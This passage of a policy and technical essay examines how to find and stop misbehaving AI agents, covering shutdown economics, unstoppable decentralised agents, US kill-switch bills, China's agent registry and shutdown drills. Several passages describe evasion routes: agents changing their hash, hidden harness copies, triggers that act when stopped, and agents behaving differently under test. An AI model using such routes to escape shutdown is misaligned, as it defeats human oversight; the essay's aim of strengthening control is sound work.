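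The company in control may also prefer not to stop the agent. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, told USA Today that cutting a data centre's power or internet access could be trivially easy, but would stop everything else in the building and expose the company to liability and angry customers. He argued that if the company doesn't have to pay for the damage caused by leaving an agent running, it may never have a rational reason to cut either.

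A simple calculation shows how this works. Stopping an agent is worthwhile if

*p* × *H* > *C*

where *p* is the probability that the agent is doing harm, *H* is the damage that stopping it would prevent, and *C* is the cost of stopping it. Suppose *p* is 20%, *H* is $1 million, and *C* is $50,000 because the company would have to shut down a shared server. The expected damage is $200,000, so the company ought to act. But if it would have to pay for only a tenth of the damage, it compares $20,000 with $50,000 and leaves the agent running.

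Greater liability would change that decision, and so might the shutdown bills before the US Congress, which would let the government order a company to act. A narrower shutdown would also change it. If stopping one virtual machine costs $500, even a company that pays for only a tenth of the damage has good reason to stop it. A record that identifies the exact virtual machine can therefore make a company more willing to act, and a shutdown drill can show in advance what each action would cost.

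Automatic quarantine removes the delay and the reluctance, but causes false alarms. If a company runs 10,000 agents that each make 1,000 requests a day, and the system wrongly blocks one request in a million, it will quarantine

10,000 × 1,000 × 0.000001 = 10

innocent agents a day. That is tolerable if a quarantine lasts a few minutes and a person reviews it. It would not be tolerable if each alarm powered off a server, so automation suits the narrow, reversible actions, and people should decide on the broader ones.

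### Agents that no single party can terminate

Every method so far depends on someone who can find the machine and stop it. *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) describes agents that may have no such person. Many independent owners provide the computers these agents run on and earn digital tokens in return. Programs on a blockchain, a ledger that thousands of computers maintain together, match tasks with computers and handle the payments. The agent's code and keys are in a trusted execution environment, so the computer's owner can't read or change them.

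Hu and Rong's clearest example is Spore.fun, a platform whose agents run on such a network, issue their own tokens to pay for their computing and can create new agents. They say that once an agent is running, not even its developers can terminate it or access its keys. They use "hardness" to mean an infrastructure's resistance to intervention by any single party. An ordinary cloud service would have low hardness because the provider could shut down any agent running on it, however sophisticated the agent was.

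Confidential hardware alone therefore doesn't make an agent unstoppable, because a cloud provider can still stop a virtual machine whose memory it can't read.

On a decentralised network, each owner can likewise unplug their own computer, but they can't see which agent is running on it and so have no reason to. If an owner does unplug it, the network can assign the agent to another computer. Even if 990 of 1,000 owners agreed to refuse the agent, the remaining ten could be enough to keep it running.

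Hu and Rong define this kind of sovereignty as the practical absence of "unilateral" override power, so several parties might still be able to override an agent by acting together. The operators of a large majority of the computers that maintain a blockchain could agree to change its rules. The maker of the protected processors could perhaps stop vouching for those the network uses, though this would also affect their honest users. Both measures would be too slow and disruptive to use against a single agent that buys too many filters.

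Such agents may still depend on ordinary companies. Hu and Rong cite Truth Terminal, an AI agent that became known through its social media account and received $50,000 in Bitcoin from an investor. Truth Terminal's hardness was lower than that of the Spore.fun agents because the platform could suspend its account. An agent that calls a vendor's model can lose access to it, and one that runs out of money can't pay for computing. Losing an account limits what the agent can do. Running out of money could end it, though perhaps only after months.

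With attestation, a network could publish the hashes of known harmful agents so that the owners of these computers could refuse to run them. But an agent that writes software could easily change its code, and therefore its hash, before moving to another computer.

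## Who keeps the records and who may act on them

A network that blocks harmful agents by their hashes needs someone to keep the list of hashes, decide what belongs on it and correct its errors. The same is true of any record that links agents to machines. Anyone who can search the record can find out where an operator's agents run. Someone with the power to order agents stopped can close down a business, by mistake or on purpose.

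### Four ways to keep the records

Suppose the purchasing agent has sent a harmful order and the supplier wants to find the harness host. Who keeps the record determines whom the supplier has to ask and who can stop the agent.

| Who keeps the record | Who can look up a machine | Who can order a stop | How an operator contests an error | What happens across borders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each operator | The operator; others have to ask or go to court | The operator, or a court | It corrects its own record | The victim may need a court in the operator's country |
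| Cloud providers | The provider; police and courts through lawful requests | The provider under its contract, or a court | It complains to the provider, then sues | Fast between countries with an agreement, slow elsewhere |
| A private federation | The registrar that enrolled the agent, and anyone the rules admit | Usually nobody; members can refuse the agent's credential | Under the federation's rules, perhaps before an arbitrator | One set of rules can cover members in many countries |
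| A state | The agencies that the law names | The agencies that the law names | Before an agency or court, if the law provides for it | Other countries can ignore the record unless they have agreed to recognise it |

Operators' own records cost little and reveal nothing to outsiders. They help an honest manufacturer find its own malfunctioning agent, but a dishonest operator can write whatever it likes in them. Honest operators' records may also have gaps. In *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office claims that most organisations can't tell how many unauthorised agents are running in their systems. Blycha, Myint and colleagues, who propose a legal registry of agents in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), believe that people in most organisations use agents without approval. Both are promoting a remedy, and neither gives a measurement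 to support these claims.

Cloud providers' records are harder for an operator to falsify, but an operator has little protection if the provider stops its virtual machine by mistake. Cloud contracts commonly let the provider suspend a customer before hearing its complaint, and they limit the compensation the provider owes. The records also cover only the provider's own servers, so they don't include a harness running on an office computer.

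A private federation is a group of registrars that follow common rules. In one design, Drake's draft registry, nobody can revoke an identity or shut an agent down. A federation could handle disputes much as the domain name system does. Domain registrars' contracts bind the holders of many domain names to a common arbitration procedure for trademark complaints, wherever they live. An agent registry could similarly offer operators an arbitration panel for correcting false entries. But the registry's rules wouldn't override national law, so a government could still order a registrar in its territory to release records or block an agent.

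A state can require operators to register, compel companies to release records and punish anyone who ignores an order to stop. These powers also make its mistakes harder to escape. A manufacturer that distrusts one cloud provider can rent from another, but it can't easily leave a compulsory state registry, so this arrangement needs the strongest appeal procedure of the four.

### What the US bills would require

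The leading US bills deal with the power to shut AI systems down or the identity of whoever is behind them. The text of the AI Kill Switch Act contains no duty to identify hardware, and the published accounts of the other bills don't mention one.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is the most detailed proposal. Its sponsors are Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, and it was introduced as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. A draft from ten days earlier covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power. It applies only to companies that offer such a system to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. Those companies would have to be able to stop the model's computation, cut off users, suspend individual accounts and shut the whole system down. They would also have to report a serious incident within 15 days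 of learning about it.

An emergency order would work as follows.

1. The Secretary of Homeland Security consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and determines that a "covered incident" has occurred. Examples are a system that sabotages its own shutdown or hides its actions from a monitor, and unintended conduct that causes ten deaths or $100 million in damage.
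2. The Secretary orders the company to take action in proportion to the incident. The company carries out the order itself. As Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains, the department would get no direct access to the company's servers.
3. The company preserves the model's weights and operating records, warns users where practicable and confirms that it has complied. Officials then verify this, for example by inspecting the site.
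4. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

A company that disobeys an order risks a penalty of up to $20 million a day. If it used the full 48 hours, waited five days for an answer and refused to comply throughout, it could owe

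7 × $20 million = $140 million

Most companies would therefore obey an order before appealing it. That is sensible in a real emergency, but a mistaken order would cause harm before anyone reviewed it.

The draft gives the right to appeal only to the company that receives the order. If the Secretary mistakenly ordered the model vendor to suspend the manufacturer's account, the manufacturer could only hope the vendor would contest the order for one customer. Outsiders might also find it hard to learn what happened. The Secretary would have to report each order to Congress, but the non-public information that companies submit would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

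The definition of an incident gives the Secretary a lot of discretion. It covers any case in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, and it sets no minimum amount of harm. The bill's examples involve critical infrastructure and evasion of monitoring, but an official could argue that an agent ordering four thousand unwanted filters also qualifies. The main limit on the Secretary would then be the requirement that any action be proportionate. But the definition excludes structured testing, so it is unclear whether the Hugging Face attack, which began in a test and spread outside it, would count. A model that a company uses only internally might fall outside the bill, because the bill applies only to companies that offer the technology to third parties.

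For the purchasing agent, the bill would apply to the model vendor, if the vendor is large enough, but not to the manufacturer or the cloud provider that only rents out the harness host. An order could close the manufacturer's account, but the harness could keep running and call another vendor's model. The bill comes closest to addressing hardware in a list of measures for officials to consider, which includes reducing the computing power a system receives, but a vendor could do that without knowing which chips had served which agent.

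The Stop Rogue AI Act deals more directly with agent records. According to Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write standards for keeping an inventory of the agents on an organisation's systems, verifying who built and operates each one, and revoking its access. Federal agencies and their contractors would have to apply these safeguards when they buy and deploy agents, while other organisations would receive guidance. The office's summary doesn't mention the machines that agents run on, although NIST could presumably include attestation as a way to verify an agent.

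Sources differ on whether and when this bill was introduced. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the sponsors were introducing it on 3 September. Gottheimer's office gives the date as 9 September. A week after that, WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) still listed it among bills that sponsors had announced but not formally introduced.

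Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require developers of advanced AI to build in a kill switch but would let them decide when to use it, so the company that bears the cost of a shutdown would also decide whether to have one. On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul objected. Paul warned that the open-ended requirement could cover search engines and software that checks prescriptions, and proposed that a committee study the risks first. Kennedy rejected that proposal as a further delay. The Senate can still take up the bill through its ordinary process.

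A fourth proposal, the Frontier Act, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN. That power applies to developers and would do little about a single agent that is already running. None of the bills seemed close to passing in mid-September. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, cites an Associated Press survey in which senators of both parties expected no AI bill to advance, and the House was about to leave until after the November elections.

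### Customer checks and logs

Rules on identifying cloud customers would help with a different step of the trace, from a virtual machine to the person who rents it. In January 2021, Executive Order 13984 told the US Commerce Department to make American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. In January 2024, the department proposed rules that would also cover foreign resellers and require providers to report foreign customers who train certain large models. The rules were still not final in January 2025, when the government revoked Executive Order 14110, the basis for the reporting requirement. The revocation left the 2021 order in place, but the proposed rules do not bind providers unless they are made final.

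Even a final version of the proposal would let providers decide much of what to record. It focused on identifying customers, so it would not have required providers to keep placement records. It also covered only foreign customers, so it would not have applied to an American manufacturer's purchasing agent.

The EU's AI Act will require companies that use high-risk AI systems to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. That would have been long enough for the 126-day search through four companies in the earlier example. But the requirement does not apply yet, the Act does not list buying spare parts as a high-risk use, and the logs don't have to name a physical server.

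The EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which has applied since August 2026, lets judicial authorities in one member state order a service provider in another to hand over data for a criminal case, normally within ten days and within eight hours in an emergency. In the United States, the CLOUD Act lets authorities demand data that an American provider stores abroad. Both laws speed up requests for records, but neither can recover the placement record for 14:03 if the provider has already deleted it. A supplier with a purely civil claim can't use the European procedure.

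### China's split registry

China has built a state registry of AI agents, designed so that no single agency knows who owns an agent. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), who work for the company that helped develop the registry and for institutions involved in running it, describe it in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*. They wrote before the public launch, which the operators had scheduled for the third quarter of 2026, so the paper has no measurements of how the registry works in practice.

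An individual who wants to register an agent goes through four steps.

1. The person proves their identity to the Ministry of Public Security, which includes a face check. They do this once, however many agents they register.
2. The ministry gives the State Information Center, a body under the national planning agency, a reference number for that person without the name. Other services that use the ministry's check get different numbers for the same person, so they can't match their records by number.
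3. The person installs the center's connector software on the computer, phone or rented cloud machine where the agent runs. The agent creates a pair of keys, and the center registers the public one and issues a credential. The credential confirms that a verified person is behind the agent but doesn't name them.
4. When the agent calls a service that requires accountability, it presents a fresh proof based on the credential. The service checks the proof and keeps a record of it.

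Companies use a separate path through the national register of organisations. He and colleagues focus on individuals, because ownership of a company's agent is less sensitive when the company's identity is already largely public.

| Holder | What it holds | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The service that the agent called | The agent's identifier and the time of each call | The owner's name and reference number |
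| State Information Center | The agent's identifier and key, and the owner's reference number | The owner's name |
| Ministry of Public Security | The owner's name and reference number | Any link to an agent |

To trace a harmful call, a legal authority first compels the center to release the reference number linked to the agent's identifier, then compels the ministry to release the name linked to that number. Only that authority sees both links. He et al. call this arrangement "split-knowledge binding".

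The trace leads to a person rather than a machine. A third body, which runs China's internet address registry, resolves the agent's identifier to its current network endpoint, but the paper describes no root of trust tying the agent's key to particular hardware and excludes compromised devices from its scope. Someone who copied the key to another computer could presumably act as the agent, and investigators would find the owner of the original key.

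### The privacy objection

The case against any central record of agents is that it lets whoever holds it watch their owners. An agent that books medical appointments, reads the news and pays bills leaves a detailed account of somebody's life. Splitting the record is a good reply when the threat is a thief or a curious employee. Suppose each agency has a 2% chance a year of leaking its database. If the leaks are independent, the chance that both occur in one year is

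0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004

or 0.04%. The multiplication doesn't work against the government itself, because one authority can compel both agencies. He and colleagues concede this openly. The barrier is legal and procedural, and no technical control would reject an improper request.

Outsiders would struggle to detect misuse. Each agency can log its own step, but nobody can currently combine the two logs to check a complete trace, because that would require both halves of the secret. Splitting the secret protects owners, but it also makes the tracing power harder to audit. The system doesn't notify owners about traces either. He et al. suggest published statistics, regular reviews of who may trace, and an independent oversight body that could demand both logs, but the system they describe includes none of these.

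Even with the split, some tracking is still possible without carrying out a trace. The center can group all of one person's agents under the same reference number. Services can pool their records about an agent because its identifier is the same everywhere. If the agent books appointments for a single household, they can soon work out whose it is.

Cryptography could make the barrier stronger. In a threshold scheme, several parties hold shares of a key, and a minimum number of them have to cooperate before anyone can read a name. With five holders and a minimum of three, an order to two agencies would not be enough to reveal a name. He and colleagues accept that such a scheme resists abuse better than theirs, but they object that it needs key management on a national scale, that a lawful trace fails if too few holders are available, and that the state would probably appoint the holders. The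 last point matters most, since five agencies that obey the same minister offer little more protection than two. A threshold scheme is worth the added complexity only if some holders, such as independent courts, can refuse to cooperate.

The owner's privacy also makes it harder for victims to recover their losses. A supplier that has lost $400 to an anonymous agent can't find out whom to sue, and has to persuade an authority to start a trace. The stated reason for this rule is that a private route to the name would also be open to companies that want to exploit it. Under this rule, a victim with a small loss may never recover anything.

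### The power to switch off credentials

The registry can also block agents. The center can revoke the credentials behind a reference number without learning who the person is. Services that check each call will then refuse all of that person's agents from their next call. This mechanism, which He and colleagues call a "pseudonymous kill switch", stops the agents from using those services, but the programs can keep running on their owner's computer.

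The rules allow the center to block agents only at the formal request of an authorised government agency, but it has the technical ability to act alone. The paper lists several open questions, including which agencies may make requests, whether a block cancels existing credentials or only prevents new ones, and how a blocked person can appeal. These should be settled before anyone relies on the system, because a person who loses access for all their agents at once may be unable to work or manage their money. The US draft at least sets deadlines for appeals, but only for the companies that receive orders.

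An agent's registration has no force abroad without an agreement between governments. Suppose a supplier in Germany receives a harmful order from an agent registered in China. The credential shows that a verified person is behind the agent, but the supplier would need German authorities to ask Chinese ones for the name. He and colleagues argue that a country whose courts restrain tracing must refuse requests from a country whose courts don't, unless the requests meet the first country's standards. They predict that the market for agents will split between these two groups of countries.

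On the same basis, they conclude that such a registry suits countries where private companies threaten people's privacy more than the state does and where courts really constrain the tracing authority. They say nobody should deploy it elsewhere. They decline to judge whether China meets these conditions, which they say requires legal analysis beyond their expertise.

### Agents on their owners' machines

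Someone who runs an open model on a home computer has no vendor or cloud provider to issue an identity. A key they create themselves doesn't show who is responsible for the agent.

In China's registry, the state fills this gap, since the owner runs the agent in their own environment and the ministry has checked the owner. Drake's draft relies on the chip maker, whose certificate for a home computer's TPM can support an identity without help from an employer or vendor. The Chinese credential can be traced only to a person, and the TPM only to a computer. A bank or an internet provider could link the person to the computer, because it has already checked its customer's identity and could record the fingerprint of the customer's TPM.

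Registration is voluntary in both systems, so neither covers an owner who wants to stay hidden. Such an owner could also pay someone else to register. He and colleagues expect a black market in verified identities, as has appeared under other real-name rules. Because the ministry checks a person only once, one willing stranger could register any number of agents. Sub-agents that share their parent's connector also share its key, so a signature can't show which of them acted.

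The US shutdown bills do little about these agents. A person who runs a downloaded model at home is far below the AI Kill Switch Act's revenue threshold, and the developer can't shut down a copy on somebody else's computer. When officials update the draft's definitions, they would have to consider how developers release model weights. They could therefore extend the bill to developers of open models, but those developers still couldn't shut down the copies.

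### Refusing unregistered agents

Services can put pressure on owners beyond the reach of the law by refusing unregistered agents. Blycha and colleagues favour making registration a condition of taking part in the economy and advise organisations to admit only registered agents. They warn that unregistered agents that can copy themselves could help destabilise economies. Refusing these agents would deny them some of the accounts and payments they need, even if nobody knew where they were running. It would also give honest operators a reason to register and keep their records current, which voluntary schemes otherwise don't provide.

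A narrower bill is before Congress. In *Rep. Laurel Lee Introduces Bipartisan Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026), Lee's office says the bill would set transparency standards for web crawlers (programs that collect online content) and crack down on those that conceal their identity. Penalising deception is easier to justify than excluding everyone who lacks credentials, because an honest owner can comply by telling the truth.

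How many honest agents a ban on unregistered agents turns away depends heavily on how easily their owners can register. Suppose 20,000 unregistered agents visit a marketplace each day and 1% of them, or 200, are fraudulent. If half of the fraudsters get around the ban by buying a registration or using the pages meant for people, the ban stops the other 100 and turns away 19,800 honest agents, or 198 for each fraudster stopped. If nine in ten honest owners then register, the ban turns away 1,980 honest agents, or about 20 for each fraudster stopped. Even the lower figure is too high for agents that look up train times, but it may be acceptable for agents that can move large sums.

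The owners who can't register are unlikely to be a random group. They include people with old computers that lack a root of trust, people without identity documents that the registrar accepts, and people whose country's registry nobody else recognises. He and colleagues acknowledge that registration becomes less voluntary as more services require it. Each new service that checks credentials keeps its own record of which agents called and when, so closing a gap in tracing this way also creates more data about people who have done nothing wrong.

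If services accept only hardware-backed credentials, chip makers also gain power. A maker that stops certifying an old chip, or withdraws its certificates after finding a flaw, would shut out every owner who depends on them. A government could order a maker to shut out a company or a whole country, and the people affected might have no contract with the maker and no court in which to object. Accepting several kinds of issuer would reduce this power. A person refused a credential by a chip maker or a ministry could use one from a bank, though each extra issuer gives fraudsters another place to try.

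A better policy for most services is to limit what an unregistered agent can do. The supplier could let any agent read its catalogue and place small prepaid orders, but require a registered identity for orders on credit. It would run the machine check only on orders large enough to justify a trace. When it refuses an agent, it should tell the operator which check failed and which registrar made the entry, so that the operator can get any mistake corrected.

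## Testing a scheme before relying on it

A supplier that lets registered agents order on credit relies on someone being able to find and stop an agent that misbehaves. An auditor or regulator should test whether anyone can. In a survey reported by Security Magazine, 56% of organisations did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system in a security incident, and only 12% had tested a controlled shutdown.

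Governments have begun to ask for such tests. In October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate advanced agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, these include drills, outside auditors and a check that shutdown mechanisms work before agents restart after an incident. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* reports that California's governor has asked experts to recommend emergency shutoffs and independent checks of them.

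### Five measures

| Measure | How to calculate it | A bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of agents in an independent sample that have a machine record | Many agents that can spend money have no record |
| True bindings | Share of checked records that name the machine the agent is really on | False records cluster at one provider, or among agents that recently moved |
| Time to the right machine | From the victim's report until investigators name the correct machine | Searches miss the deadline, or quickly name the wrong machine |
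| Time to a confirmed stop | From the order until the last action by the agent or anything it started | The dashboard shows a stop while orders keep arriving |
| Other users affected | Number of other customers whose work the stop interrupts | Stopping one agent takes down a whole server |

To measure coverage, the auditor needs a sample from outside the registry, since every agent in the registry has a record. Suppliers' logs are one source, and cloud providers' lists of customers whose machines call a model vendor are another. If 160 of 200 sampled agents have a record, coverage is 80%, with a margin of error of

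1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.055

or about five and a half percentage points either way. A larger sample reduces this error but still misses any agent that passes for a human visitor.

To test bindings, the auditor picks records at random and checks them at unannounced times, because a record is most likely to be right just after the agent renews its lease. The cloud provider's placement record shows which server to check. Someone with access then has to look for the harness there, since a server can sign for a harness that runs elsewhere. If 5% of bindings were false, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 59 would be 0.95⁵⁹, or about 5%. An auditor who finds 59 true bindings in a row can therefore be fairly confident that at least 95% are true. Twenty in a row would be much weaker evidence, because that would happen 36% of the time even if 5% were false.

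An auditor can best measure how long investigators take to find the right machine by planting a case. The auditor runs a test agent on a known machine and has a supplier report one of the agent's orders, giving investigators only the time, the network address and the order itself. Some tests should start at night or on a weekend. The auditor should report the share of searches that meet a fixed deadline rather than the average time, because an average would leave out searches that never succeed. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, suggests a quicker check, which is to pick a service account at random and time how long it takes to find out what the account has done in the last 90 days and what it can reach.

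The auditor should also record when the harm occurred, because even a ten-minute search does little to limit harm that began weeks before the report. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga writes that a false tip one of Anthropic's models sent to Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days.

How quickly a stop must take effect depends on what the agent can do in the meantime. The UK AI Security Institute detected unusual data transfers during one of its own tests on 28 July 2026, then ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour, according to Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*. If the purchasing agent orders 4,000 filters every five minutes, an hour's delay would let it order 48,000. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for running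 agents, recommends setting a time limit for withdrawing an agent's authority and calling in people when the limit passes. Its audit records would include the delay, the actions completed beforehand and any remaining exposure.

To count the other users a stop affects, the auditor can place harmless workloads for invented customers on the same server and see which ones fail. The auditor has to read this count together with the stop time, because a stop that does nothing will also leave other users unaffected. Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) warns that organisations may suspend far too much if they can't tell how far an incident extends. The US practices also call for pausing similar agents, so some wider interruptions may be deliberate, and the auditor should count these separately from accidental ones.

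### What counts as a confirmed stop

A report that an agent has stopped may be true of only one of its processes. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a case in which a controller cancels a task, revokes its token and sees the local process exit, but a worker on another machine can still act on a message the task had already queued. Revoking a token also doesn't necessarily revoke other tokens derived from it or stop jobs that a service has already accepted.

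Under their remedy, the system stops issuing new authority for the task, and every service that could carry out its actions blocks requests that depend on the old authority. Each service then accounts for what it accepted before the block. If the remote worker also serves another customer, it can continue that customer's work, but only under that customer's authority.

The check can return stopped, not stopped or indeterminate. Zhu and Wang show why the third result is necessary. If an outside service doesn't reveal its pending jobs and can't block them, no checker can reliably tell whether it has no jobs left or has a delayed job that is about to run, because both look the same from outside. An auditor should count an indeterminate result as an unconfirmed stop, however long the service has been quiet.

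### A shutdown drill with several agents

Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*, published in November 2026, proposes "stand-down drills", in which an organisation orders its agents to stop, then checks that they can no longer access its systems and have stopped all activity. The drill has to involve agents working as a team, because tests of single agents can miss what a group can do, as the Hugging Face attack showed. Participants in a NIST workshop also said that isolating one host may not contain an agent that uses several connected services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

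A drill for the manufacturer could use three test agents. The purchasing agent coordinates the work, a price agent on a second virtual machine compares suppliers, and a freight agent at another cloud provider books deliveries. All orders and bookings go to dummy companies run by the auditor, on a network isolated from real suppliers. Before the drill, the auditor sets up tasks that could keep running after the purchasing agent stops.

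| Planted item | Check after the stop |
|---|---|
| A credential that the purchasing agent passed to the price agent | Try it at every service that used to accept it |
| An order waiting in a queue and a job scheduled for 02:00 | Inspect the queue and schedule, and watch the dummy supplier until both times have passed |
| A delivery task handed to the freight agent | Look for the running task and for new bookings |
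| A copy of the harness on a spare machine | Look for its process and its calls to any model vendor |
| A program that starts ordering when it stops receiving a regular signal from the purchasing agent | Confirm that staff disabled it, and keep watching for longer than it waits |

The last item comes from Lu (2026), who points out in *Safe AI Evaluation* that stopping an agent can trigger new activity. The drill then has six steps.

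1. The auditor seals the list of planted items and chooses a starting time that the on-call staff don't know.
2. The dummy supplier reports a harmful order, and staff search for the machine.
3. Once they have named it, an authorised person orders the whole team of agents to stop.
4. Staff disable any program that reacts to a missing signal, stop the agents, cancel their tasks and schedules, and withdraw their credentials.
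5. Someone who took no part in the stop makes the checks in the table, using logs that the agents could not alter.
6. The auditor opens the sealed list and records each item as stopped, not stopped or indeterminate.

If staff report success at 14:32, the auditor can't confirm the stop until after 02:00, when the scheduled job would have run. The measured stop time ends at the agents' last action, but the auditor has to wait longer to check that no other action follows. The copy is probably the hardest item, because it is not in the registry and staff may have to find it through network logs.

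Lu also warns that a capable agent may recognise a test and behave differently, so the orders should look like ordinary work and the monitoring results should never reach the agents. If records of who started which task are incomplete, staff may also stop unrelated work to be safe. The auditor can test for this by giving the freight agent a second, legitimate job for another customer and checking that this job continues.

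In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky suggests withdrawing permission halfway through a series of simulated changes. He also suggests hiding a malicious instruction in a document that the agent has to summarise, to test whether the agent obeys the instruction or treats it as data. The second test matters here because staff may have to stop an agent that has been hijacked.

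### Published results

Results from complete drills are hard to find. Tsipursky ends by asking which network operator can show an independent record of a stopped task, including the delayed work that never ran. Most available results come from tests of software components.

*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) measured pause, cancel and timeout controls in several agent frameworks, the toolkits that developers use to build harnesses. All four framework designs that could pause an action for human approval let a parallel action take effect during the same step, too quickly for a human to prevent it. Cancelling a tool stopped it in some cases but not in others, depending on the programming language and how the tool ran. A drill therefore has to use the same tools as the real agents.

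Some software has no suitable control to test. According to *Airlock* (2026), a version of the A2A protocol, which agents use to communicate, lets an operator cancel tasks only one at a time and doesn't guarantee that cancellation succeeds. The version of CrewAI it examined has time and iteration limits but no stop command.

Zhu and Wang tested their method in a small test suite with no real cloud provider. In three runs, a scheduled action still went through after the task was cancelled or its authority withdrawn, because the receiving service had no block in place. In two runs with such a block, the action was rejected. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) simulated a compromised payment agent in a group of ten with three levels of delegation, and some actions still went through while the revocation spread. The auditor should count such actions even when every agent eventually stops.

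Other published exercises test different things. *ShutdownMod* (2026) tests how models reply to a stop request inserted in a recorded conversation. This can show whether a model would agree to stop, but not whether its queued orders would also stop. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four RAND exercises in which participants acted as senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue agents. These exercises tested decisions, not the ability to shut anything down.

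### From separate rates to an overall figure

The first four measures can be combined if the auditor sets deadlines for finding and stopping an agent. The share of harmful agents that the scheme stops is

*P* = *c* × *b* × *f* × *s*

where *c* is coverage, *b* the share of covered agents with true bindings, *f* the share of those that investigators find in time, and *s* the share of found agents that they stop successfully. The figures below are invented for illustration. They follow 1,000 ordinary agents that malfunction and 1,000 agents whose operators deliberately evade the scheme.

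| Step | Rate | Ordinary agents remaining | Evasive agents remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful agents | | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Covered by a record | 80% ordinary, 20% evasive | 800 | 200 |
| Binding is true | 95% | 760 | 190 |
| Found in time | 90% | 684 | 171 |
| Successfully stopped | 90% | 616 | 154 |

The scheme stops about 62% of the ordinary agents and 15% of the evasive ones, although three of the four rates are at least 90% in both groups.

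Each rate must apply only to agents that passed the step before. If the auditor measured *f* on all reports, including those about agents with no record, the calculation would count the missing records twice. The auditor can check the rates by starting 100 ordinary test agents and trying the whole process on them. If the rates are right, staff should stop about 62 agents, though random variation means the number would usually fall anywhere between 52 and 71. A result of 45 would suggest that the auditor had measured the separate rates on easier cases.

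The number of other users affected can make a scheme unacceptable, even though it is not part of the product. If each of the 616 successful stops interrupted 12 other customers, the scheme would cause 7,392 interruptions, not counting false alarms.

### Why ordinary coverage overstates protection

An operator who evades registration, for example by sending an agent through web pages meant for people, also keeps the agent out of the auditor's sample. The sample therefore consists mostly of agents that are easy to cover.

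Even a perfect sample of all agents would hide the problem if evasive ones were rare. If they made up 1% of agents, overall coverage with the invented figures would be

0.99 × 80% + 0.01 × 20% = 79.4%

which is almost the same as the figure for ordinary agents. But evasive agents may cause much more than 1% of the harm. If half of the harmful agents were evasive, the scheme would stop about 38% of harmful agents instead of 62%.

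To measure coverage of evasive agents, the auditor has to create some. A team of testers could launch 50 harmless agents and try to keep them out of the records, using self-hosted models, borrowed test accounts and unregistered machines. The auditor knows where each agent runs and can check which ones have a record. If ten do, measured coverage is 20%, although with a sample this small the true rate could plausibly be from 11% to 33%. The result also depends on the testers' skill and budget, and a determined criminal may avoid being recorded more often than they do.

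The calculation probably also overstates how well the scheme works, because it assumes that evasive agents perform like ordinary ones after the first step. An operator who registers an agent as cover may run the harness on a different machine, move it without notice or prepare a copy. If only 60% of evasive agents' bindings were true, investigators found 60% of those agents in time and 70% of the stops worked, the overall figure would fall from 15% to 5%. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that researchers don't yet know whether people can stop a system designed to evade them. The auditor should therefore run the full drill on the testers' evasive agents too.

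### Which measure to improve first

Because the four rates multiply, adding one percentage point to the lowest rate increases the share of agents stopped the most. For evasive agents in the invented example, the lowest rate is coverage, at 20%. Raising it to 40% would double the share stopped, from about 15% to 31%. Perfect bindings, searches and stops would together raise the share only to 20%, since the other 80% of evasive agents would still have no record.

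Signing up more honest operators would raise the published coverage figure without changing this result. A regulator should start with records that don't depend on the operator's cooperation, such as cloud providers' placement records, which would also cover unregistered agents on rented servers. If these records raised coverage of evasive agents to 50% and the other rates stayed the same, the scheme would stop about 38% of evasive agents. The testers should then repeat the test with machines outside those providers' data centres, because real evaders would probably move there.
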